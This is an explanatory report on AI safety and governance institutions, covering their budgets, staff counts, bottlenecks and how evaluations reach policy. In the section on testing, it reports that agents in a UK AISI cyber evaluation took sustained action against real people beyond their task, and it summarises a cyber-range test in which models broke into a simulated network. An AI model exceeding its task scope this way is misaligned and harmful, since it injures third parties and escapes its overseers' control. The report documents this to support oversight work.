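# Institutions working on AI safety and governance: how to map them, where capacity is short, and what carries research into policy

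## What these institutions are and how they came about

Institutions working on AI safety and governance are the government bodies, nonprofits and research groups that test advanced AI models, make or enforce rules for the companies that build them, or advise the people who make those rules. Britain and the United States announced the first state institutes of this kind in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions that had such a body, or something close to it, by October 2024.

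Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, counts models as frontier if they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so each new release can push older models out of the category. The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether users can get round the safeguards that should stop it from giving expert help with a biological weapon.

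### Four kinds of institution

State testing institutes, usually called AI safety institutes, are government bodies whose technical staff test advanced models and advise on their risks. Most have no power to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It publishes test results, a report on trends in frontier AI, and Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. In one recent comparison, UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, argues that the state should do such work because companies' own safety research follows no common standard and tests that touch national security require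 very sensitive knowledge. The American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the Commerce Department and has had three names since 2023.

Regulators can compel companies to act. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and its AI Safety unit (A3) deals with the most capable ones. The Office also produces codes of practice, which set out how companies can meet the Act's requirements.

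Independent research groups and evaluators belong to neither government nor the AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It tests models and checks what companies claim about their own safety. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A newer proposal would give such groups a formal role as independent verification organisations.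 *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that enthusiasm for the idea is ahead of the work on its design, and that much of the knowledge needed to build such a system does not yet exist.

Policy organisations mostly write proposals for other people to carry out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the survey by Araujo and colleagues and also responds to government consultations, including one on a draft guideline from the US centre. Such proposals are often about the institutes themselves. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making UK AISI independent, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* asks lawmakers to give the US centre enough resources and authority.

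### Chronology

The first state AI safety institute was British. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and announced in November, the month of the Bletchley summit, that it would become the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan followed in February 2024, and the EU AI Office opened early that year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, according to *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024).

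In 2025, governments began dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain replaced it with "Security" in February. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, removed the word from the name of its industry consortium in late May 2026, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The international network has also dropped the word, and NIST now lists the group as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

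The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In September, President Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October the US centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

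### The first-wave typology and the bodies that no longer fit it

Araujo and colleagues treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with shared features. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and they left the rest of AI policy to other departments. None had regulatory powers. The researchers count this as an advantage as well as a limit, because a body that cannot punish anyone stays small and avoids some of the political fights that come with regulating a large industry. The institutes still had leverage as government bodies, since a company that refused a voluntary test might face compulsory ones later.

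The model centred on evaluations, with three functions around them. Research meant finding reproducible ways to measure dangerous capabilities. Standards meant turning those measurements into protocols and guidelines for industry. Cooperation meant connecting governments, companies and researchers, including through agreements to share methods across borders. The three bodies were at very different stages. In 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American one had the most detailed plans, and the Japanese one had ruled out doing its own research and development. The typology therefore describes intentions as much as practice, and it is based on the British institute and two others that followed Britain's lead.

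The survey cites critics who thought the institutes were too narrow, too likely to duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, or too close to the companies whose models they needed access to.

Several bodies did not fit the type from the start. The EU AI Office tests models and sends representatives to the institutes' meetings, but it is a regulator. France's evaluation centre gave more weight to innovation, Singapore converted an existing research centre, and China's AI safety network had little visible government involvement. Araujo and colleagues guessed that a second wave might put innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety, which they thought might appeal to India and other developing countries.

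They did not foresee that a founding member would move that way. On paper the US centre keeps most of the first-wave form. It is a technical government body that evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and works through voluntary agreements. But its mandate has changed. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include assessing foreign rivals' systems, tracking international competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". MeriTalk's account of the June 2025 renaming gives nearly the same list, so the break with the 2024 type dates from then, and the later change to "Super Intelligence" altered little in the formal remit. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for the centre in March covered AI adoption, competition with China,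 and security, but did not mention safety.

UK AISI remains much closer to the original. It has no power to regulate, and it states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Its scope has narrowed, though. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months, ending in a focus on national security, and argues that the change of name pushed civil society's concerns out of scope. Loss of control of AI remained in scope. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to Parliament about the renamed institute and said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

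### From a test to a rule

Before a finding about a model can become a rule, a tester has to get access to the model, run a sound test and report the result. Someone with influence then has to read the report, and someone with authority has to make a decision. A result that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026 got through most of these steps. Other cases from the same year show where a finding can stop.

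In both Britain and the United States, government institutes need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the public release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The US centre works through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. Developers can also refuse access, and the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

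Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a machine with a network connection but no login for the company's Windows domains, and had to extract the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services more easily than UK AISI had intended.

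Testing can also stop for reasons inside the institute. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Most evaluation work resumed only around the start of October, after AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026).

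UK AISI published the Zero Energy result with a long list of caveats. Outside evaluators often need the developer's agreement to publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the text of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it made no redactions. It did redact METR's work on how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. Governments can also withhold findings. Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US centre stopped publishing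 its research, although a NIST news list from mid-November includes new guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training and testing.

Zero Energy reached policymakers quickly. TRT Haber reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the findings before he spoke to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice alongside the publication. Members of Parliament have not always had such a quick response. In September 2026 a committee complained, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, that it had asked UK AISI for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for confirmation, and then been offered a date during the recess.

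In Britain, the chain from research to policy has so far stopped at the decision stage. The NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours, but this created no new duty. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four proposed guardrails, among them independent checks on developers, for an agreement that Britain hopes to reach through the G20 in 2027. An earlier finding had also led to a warning. About a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* reported that UK AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had tested before.

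After the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, one committee chair asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in another letter on the UK Parliament site. Britain had passed no frontier AI bill as of early 2026, so the government would have to be persuaded to legislate before a finding there could lead to binding rules for developers. The EU already has a statute, so a finding can lead directly to enforcement.

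### Capacity, bottleneck and translation

An institution's capacity is what it can do with its staff, money, access and authority. For a testing institute, this means how many models it can obtain, how well it can test them and how much it can report. An institution's bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose increase would raise its output most. The step at which work stops is a clue to the bottleneck but is not enough to identify it. Extra testers do not help if a developer withholds the model. More models would not have helped UK AISI when it paused its own cyber tests, because it lacked a secure place to run them.

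Research has been translated into policy when someone with authority makes a decision they would not have made without the finding. This is hard to check. Burnham told the committee that his intervention came from UK AISI and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The passages he read out from the institute's letter to him were about AI systems that build their successors and did not mention Zero Energy. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him, points out in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that a parliamentary report had set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier. The NCSC's advice is more clearly linked to the test, because the agency issued it in response. Even there the influence was limited. Peter Haigh, the NCSC official who wrote the advice, acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*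 that none of the measures was new and that only the urgency had changed.

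## How to count and compare the institutions

A map of institutions lists them with a few facts about each. Whoever makes it has to decide which ones to include, what to count and which sources to trust. These choices can greatly affect the results. In the most detailed public count of people working on AI safety, about half of the apparent growth in policy staff since 2022 comes from a revised estimate for 2022.

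### Inclusion rules, units and sources

The inclusion rule sets what a body must do to appear on the map. A loose rule lets in doubtful cases. For example, Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, a directory of 117 organisations in 16 countries, lists a French company but notes that it was included only because a user asked and that no strong source confirms its safety mission. A strict rule leaves out people who do similar work under another label, such as university researchers who call their field "responsible AI".

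The next choice is whether to count organisations or staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. Technical work here means research on AI systems, including evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Non-technical work means policy, governance and advocacy. A count of organisations gives a researcher working alone the same weight as Google DeepMind's safety teams, so McAleese also estimates full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two people working half-time as one. In his table, the five largest technical entries account for about 30% of the active staff.

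Publications are easier to count than people, but it is less clear what they measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of safety work in what AI companies publish, but its author warns that this may have little to do with the variable of interest. Commenters listed Anthropic publications that the analysis had missed. They also pointed out that companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of general science. Publications can also grow much faster than staff. A comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese's earlier post from 2022, cites a paper that found fewer than 20 alignment posts and preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. That is growth of over 80% a year, compared with 28% a year for the number of technical researchers in the post's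 model.

McAleese's tables have no columns for legal power or money. Knowing how much money an institution has would show what it can buy, including computing time for tests.

Name, budget, headcount and legal power need separate columns because each can change while the others stay the same. A map organised by name would count the US centre as three institutions, though it never gained the power to regulate. McAleese's tables list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that moved from research towards advocacy, both as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation founded that year. UK AISI is also in both tables, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. Its total of 75 is more than the 50 listed for the EU AI Office, but only the Office can compel a developer to do anything. Budget is a poor guide to staff or power, since an institution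 may leave money unspent or pass it on as grants.

### Counting people

In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work. His September 2025 estimate was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in total. He found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool. He then checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" of its FTEs.

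The 2025 post gives no margins of error. The tables in the 2022 post give estimates with wide ranges: 277 technical researchers (99 to 558) and 86 non-technical researchers (41 to 203).

Commenters thought some counts were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the table lists 10. The same commenter said that the post omitted many Chinese groups, and that it missed many academics because it counted only people employed at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Others thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the governance of transformative AI. That would be about six people, close to the four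 in the 2022 table, so much of the centre's apparent growth comes from a change in who was counted.

One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current technical count might be 50% to 100% too low, which would put the real number between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he estimated their past size. The second change raises the old figures but is not evidence that the current count leaves people out, so the reader's correction is probably too large.

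The growth rate depends on which figures one compares. Over three years, growth from 300 to 600 is about 26% a year, and growth from 100 to 500 is about 71%. The curve McAleese fitted to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year, which would double their number in about 3.6 years.

Part of the gap comes from a changed dataset. According to the post's appendix, the 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and McAleese found 604. The difference of 120 includes both organisations missing from the old list and growth that the old model did not predict. The founding years in his tables allow a cleaner comparison. Organisations that already existed in 2022 have about 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, well above the original 300 and 100. The revised starting point therefore explains 86 of the 304 technical FTEs that the field seems to have gained, and 194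 of the 389 non-technical ones.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2022, made in 2022 | 300 | 100 |
| Estimate for 2025, rounded | 600 | 500 |
| Yearly growth between these two estimates | 26% | 71% |
| 2022 total, recalculated from the 2025 tables | 386 | 294 |
| 2025 total in the same tables | 604 | 489 |
| Yearly growth within the 2025 tables | 16% | 18% |
| McAleese's fitted rate, 2010–2025 | 21% | about 30% |

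Growth calculated from the 2025 tables is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that every organisation was as large in 2022 as in 2025. It counts Anthropic as 40 technical FTEs in both years, for example, although the 2022 post gave it 15. McAleese's fitted curves rest on the same assumption, so they start too high and are too flat. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

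The fitted growth rate for non-technical staff has even weaker support. McAleese found that a straight line fitted the data well, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth rate isn't constant. Compounding from 10 FTEs in 2010 to about 490 in 2025 gives his figure of 30% a year, which may be how he reached it. Those 10 are Google DeepMind's current governance staff, assigned to 2010 because the company was founded that year.

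The number of technical staff has probably grown by 16% to 26% a year since 2022. The range for non-technical staff, 18% to 71%, is too wide to show whether policy work grew faster than technical research. One commenter thought policy work had grown more slowly. McAleese also points to Google Scholar, where the number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 by 2025, or about 88% a year. But some of them may have added the tag to describe work they were already doing.

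No full count for 2026 seems to have replaced this one. The nearest newer figure covers only AI companies and comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). Mentat, a website that summarised the column, gives the tally as 373 people, or 3.4% of staff, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. Six months earlier, McAleese's two tables had a total of 25 people at OpenAI. Hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. A broader idea of safety could explain it, since Olson also writes about errors and effects on mental health, and Mentat notes that the column leaves "safety role" undefined.

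### Which harms belong on the map

Much of the disagreement over numbers is about which harms count. McAleese's 2022 post defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out nearer problems such as biased systems and the safety of self-driving cars. The 2025 list is less strict and includes 15 FTEs each for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which do much of their work on people's rights, jobs and public services.

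People who prefer a narrow map want to find neglected work. As the 2022 post argues, an extra researcher is worth more in a field with few others, and a total that combines a small field with a large one hides the shortage in the small one. A surplus of one kind of expert also does not make up for a lack of another, because someone who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons may know little about discrimination law.

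The case for a broad map starts from harms that people already suffer, such as unfair decisions about jobs or credit and dangerous advice from chatbots. These harms often involve the same companies and models as the risks that a narrow map covers, and the same regulator may have to deal with both. A narrow map also leaves out many of the bodies that can already compel companies to act, including data-protection authorities and consumer regulators. Definitions have political effects too, as the complaint about UK AISI's change of name shows.

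A stricter rule that excluded the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and three quarters of the Leverhulme Centre would reduce McAleese's non-technical total by about 49 FTEs, or a tenth. A broader rule could raise the total by much more, because it would include whole regulators.

The apparent gap also depends on which bodies are counted. The EU AI Office is the only regulator among the 45 bodies in the non-technical table, so the field seems to lack legal power most. If the map also includes data-protection and consumer authorities, legal power looks less scarce, and the shortage may instead be of officials who can test a frontier model. Both readings can be right about different harms. A useful map would record which harms each body works on and give separate totals, so that readers can apply their own definition.

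### Finding the bottleneck

A headcount shows how many people an institution has, but not whether more people would help. Development economists face a similar problem with a poor country that lacks savings, schools, roads and reliable courts all at once.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argue against handing such a country a long list of reforms, because governments have limited political capital and removing one distortion can make another worse. In their model, the shadow price of a distortion is the direct welfare gain from reducing that distortion slightly. They recommend starting with the distortion where this gain looks largest, which they call the most binding constraint, because the side effects on other distortions are almost impossible to work out in advance.

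Their search follows a decision tree based on a simple model of growth:

growth = σ × [r × (1 − τ) − ρ]

Here *r* is the return on investment, *τ* is the share that investors lose to taxes or expropriation, *ρ* is the cost of finance, and *σ* measures how readily people put off consumption. Growth may be low because the return is poor, investors cannot keep it, or finance costs too much. Each of these causes can be broken down further. Poor returns, for example, might come from a lack of skilled workers or from bad infrastructure.

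Quantities alone do not show which branch to follow. Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings and little schooling in the 1990s, and both grew slowly. Borrowing was expensive in Brazil, where the real overnight interest rate was above 30% in 1998, and the country had borrowed heavily abroad. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks lent spare money to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. Educated workers likewise earned an unusually high premium in Brazil and a below-average one in El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was holding Brazil back, while El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in.

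A later guide to the method, Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, sets out a fuller approach. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, draw four signs of a binding constraint from this work:

- The scarce input has a high price.
- Investment or growth rises when more of the input becomes available.
- Firms go to some trouble to get round the shortage.
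- Firms that need little of the input do better than firms that need a lot.

They add that an input is binding only if it is scarcer than the other inputs it works with. A country with poor schools can gain little from improving them if another input is scarcer.

Most of what an AI safety institution needs, such as pre-deployment access or permission to publish, has no market price. The best substitute for a price is to look at what the institution has left over. An unused input is probably not the bottleneck, and the place where work piles up suggests what is missing.

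| Observation | Likely bottleneck | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts stay empty and money remains unspent | Hiring | The posts are new, or the government has frozen recruitment |
| Every post is full, and the institution turns down useful work | Money | Managers have chosen poor priorities |
| Testers are ready, but models come out untested | Access | The institution has no secure place to run the tests |
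| Finished reports remain unpublished | Permission | The reports are weak, or contain details that would help attackers |
| The institution publishes findings and nobody acts on them | Authority | Officials considered the findings and disagreed |

Suppose an institute has enough staff to test twelve models a year, but has access to only five and permission to publish on three. Doubling the staff would add no published reports. Permission to publish on every model it tests would raise the total from three to five, and access would then be the limit. People who look at different stages of the same institution can therefore disagree about what it needs. The example is simplified, since an unpublished report can still influence a minister who reads it.

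The constraint changes in real economies too. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues took this as a sign that weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew.

Each sign needs checking, and the third column of the table is often the hardest part. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in a study of AI companies' hiring that job advertisements show which posts a company wants to fill, not who already works there. Twenty vacancies could belong to a large team that is growing or to one that has just started. It helps to know how long each post has been open and why candidates turned it down.

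The other signs from growth diagnostics can help separate the explanations. If access is the bottleneck, evaluators should be finding ways to work without it, for instance by testing open-weight models, and groups that don't need access should be doing better than those that do. The most persuasive evidence would be a change over time, such as an institute that gained access to more models and then produced more with the same staff, but few institutions have existed long enough to provide it.

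### Capacity and autonomy

A government body can have enough staff and money but be unable to use them as its experts think best. In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) describes four approaches to measuring the quality of a state body, which look at its procedures (such as whether it recruits on merit), its capacity, its output and its autonomy. He rejects output measures and proposes judging state bodies on capacity and autonomy together.

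Fukuyama defines capacity as resources and the professionalism of the staff, which is narrower than everything an institution can do. Autonomy is officials' freedom to decide how to carry out their mandate without detailed political instructions. More autonomy is not always better, because officials with little competence can do more damage if nobody controls them, whereas competent ones may lose more from interference. Together, the two dimensions explain why advisers tell poor countries to reduce the autonomy of their bureaucracies while rich countries try to increase it.

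A testing institute could therefore have skilled staff and good access to models while a minister decides what it may publish. More money would raise its capacity but not its autonomy. Another institute could be free to choose its tests but have too few people able to run them. Capacity and autonomy can also differ within one government. The GovLab's *What is Governance?* quotes Fukuyama's description of governments as "complex collections of organizations". A single score for Britain or the United States would hide the difference between a testing institute and the department above it.

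His rejection of output measures is hard to reconcile with the search for a bottleneck, which depends on knowing what would raise output. The two are compatible if output is used only to compare an institution with its own past. Comparing institutions by how many reports they publish would be misleading, because that number depends on how many models developers release and how much each government allows to be published, and because one careful test can matter more than ten routine ones.

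Critics replied to Fukuyama in 2013 that he concentrated too much on governments and ignored private governance, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013). This objection is serious for AI safety because a group like METR doesn't answer to a government minister, but Anthropic could redact its work. A measure of such groups' autonomy has to cover their independence from companies as well as from governments.

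## Money and staff in the British, American and European bodies

Fukuyama's definition of capacity starts with resources and professional staff. UK AISI has several times the budget of the US centre, and its technical staff is more than twice the size of the EU AI Office's entire safety unit. The exact size of its lead is hard to state because published comparisons mix annual budgets with multi-year totals, and estimates of UK AISI's staff range from 75 to about 250.

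| Body | Budget | Total staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66m a year, out of £240m from 2025; another £120m announced in October 2026 | About 250 (August 2025); a later press report has about 100 (2026) | About 90 (August 2025) |
| US centre | $10m a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Office, all units | €46.5m in initial funding | 145 (July 2026) | Unclear |
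| EU AI Office, safety unit (A3) | No separate figure | 38 (July 2026); other counts run from 35 to just over 40 | More than half (2026) |

### Budgets and the funding ratio

UK AISI started with £100m, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The government gave it £240m in 2025, and an opinion column in Mint puts its annual budget at about £66m. At that rate, £240m would last just over three and a half years.

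The New York Times gives a larger figure, £360m of government money. This is likely to be a total since 2023, because the first two sums come to £340m. It also equals the £240m plus the £120m announced in October 2026, but the article came out before that announcement.

The newest funding for UK AISI is "an additional £120 million investment" promised in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not say how long the money must last. The same document spreads £23m for a new AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120m also covers three years, UK AISI's budget would rise from £66m to about £106m a year. It would rise to £96m a year if the money covers four years, and to £186m if it covers one.

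The £120m is less than a third of the AI security money in that Budget, which totals more than £415m according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK. Much of the rest goes to new bodies and programmes, including a £100m AI Biosecurity Lab and a £70m centre for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems. These will probably compete with UK AISI for some specialists, so the Budget may raise the institute's spending faster than its headcount.

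The US centre has had no such increase. It received $10m in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The money was part of $55m for AI research at NIST, of which "up to $10 million" was for expanding the centre, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. The deal also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, which is one of the centre's tasks.

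Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120m as $161m, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate £66m is about $88m, so Britain spends 8.8 times as much on its institute as the United States does, though this ratio changes a lot depending on what one counts.

| What the comparison counts | Britain | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's budget for each institute | $88m | $10m | 8.8 |
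| The same, if the US centre also had a $10m loan spread over two years | $88m | $15m | 5.9 |
| UK AISI against all of NIST's AI research | $88m | $55m | 1.6 |
| UK AISI's total funding against one American year | $480m | $10m | 48 |

The second row matters because American agencies can get money from outside their yearly appropriation, such as loans from the Technology Modernization Fund to improve their computer systems. Including a loan of this size lowers the ratio by a third, even with the same British figure. The last row shows a mistake that readers of the New York Times article could easily make, because the article puts the £360m next to the American $10m a year.

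The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says the centre's $10m is about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies about £60m a year for UK AISI, which is a quarter of £240m. The difference between 8 and 8.8 is small and may only reflect rounding.

The ratio of 8.8 is the most useful figure for comparing the two institutes because it uses one year's funding for each. It is less useful for comparing how much each country spends on understanding AI, because both also fund work elsewhere. NIST has another $45m for AI research, though some of that work has little to do with frontier models, and Britain funds related work outside UK AISI. If the £120m does cover three years and Congress keeps the centre's funding at $10m, the ratio will rise to about 14.

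The EU AI Office began with €46.5m, about $55m, according to Transformer. That is less than half of UK AISI's first £100m, and it has to pay for more kinds of work. The Office's six units write guidelines and codes of practice, enforce the AI Act and encourage companies and governments to use AI. The safety unit's budget alone would be a fairer comparison with UK AISI, but the usual figures cover the whole Office.

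### Counting the staff

UK AISI said it employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical jobs, according to Transformer. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in 2026. The institute is unlikely to have lost 150 people while its funding was growing, so the newspaper may have counted mostly technical staff, which would fit the earlier figure.

McAleese's outside count from September 2025 was lower still, at 75 FTEs, less than a third of the number the institute had given a month before. Some of the difference may be administrative staff whom he did not mean to include, but he also counted only 50 technical FTEs, while the institute reported about 90 technical people. A count based on web pages and LinkedIn can evidently miss many of a government body's staff.

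The size of the US centre is less clear. Associated Press calls it "tiny", and its $10m budget allows a rough estimate. UK AISI's £66m works out at about £264,000 ($354,000) for each of 250 staff, which covers computing and other costs as well as pay. At the same rate, $10m would support about 28 people. The US centre could employ more by spending less on computing or by borrowing staff from elsewhere in NIST.

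The European figures are better documented. When the AI Office opened in 2024, the Commission planned a staff of about 100. Twenty would move from its digital department and the other 80 would be national experts and contract staff, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. In September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, Transformer reported. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official who put the total at 145 in late July 2026. Seven months after its deadline, the Office was still about 15 people short of the 160 that its plan implied. Departures may explain some of the shortfall, because the plan covered only new recruits.

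Counts of the safety unit differ by a few people:

- Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff and that most had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports her written reply, which came before the Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.
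- The official whom Soares quotes gave 38 for the safety team and 34 for the team that handles regulation and compliance.
- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, gives 37.
- Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people at the Office work on enforcement.

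Ordinary turnover could explain differences of this size, and so could leaving out trainees or people on loan from national governments. The two Commission figures, 38 and just over 40, are the best ones to use. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a later estimate that agrees with them, from a September New York Times report that put the unit's staff at about 40.

The Commission wants 38 extra posts for the AI Office, whose safety unit already has 38 people, and the matching numbers caused some confusion in July. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If the budget passes as proposed, the Office would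 grow from 145 to 183 people, but some of the new staff may join units other than the safety unit.

### The call for 160 staff

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to enlarge the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), on a Czech website for company founders. In Sweden, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives a similar estimate of more than 150. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people across the safety and compliance units, which together had 72 in July 2026.

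The site AI Founders argues that with 36 officials, the Commission will mostly act on complaints, so a company's main risk is that somebody reports it. It argues that with even half of the 160, the Commission could check companies systematically.

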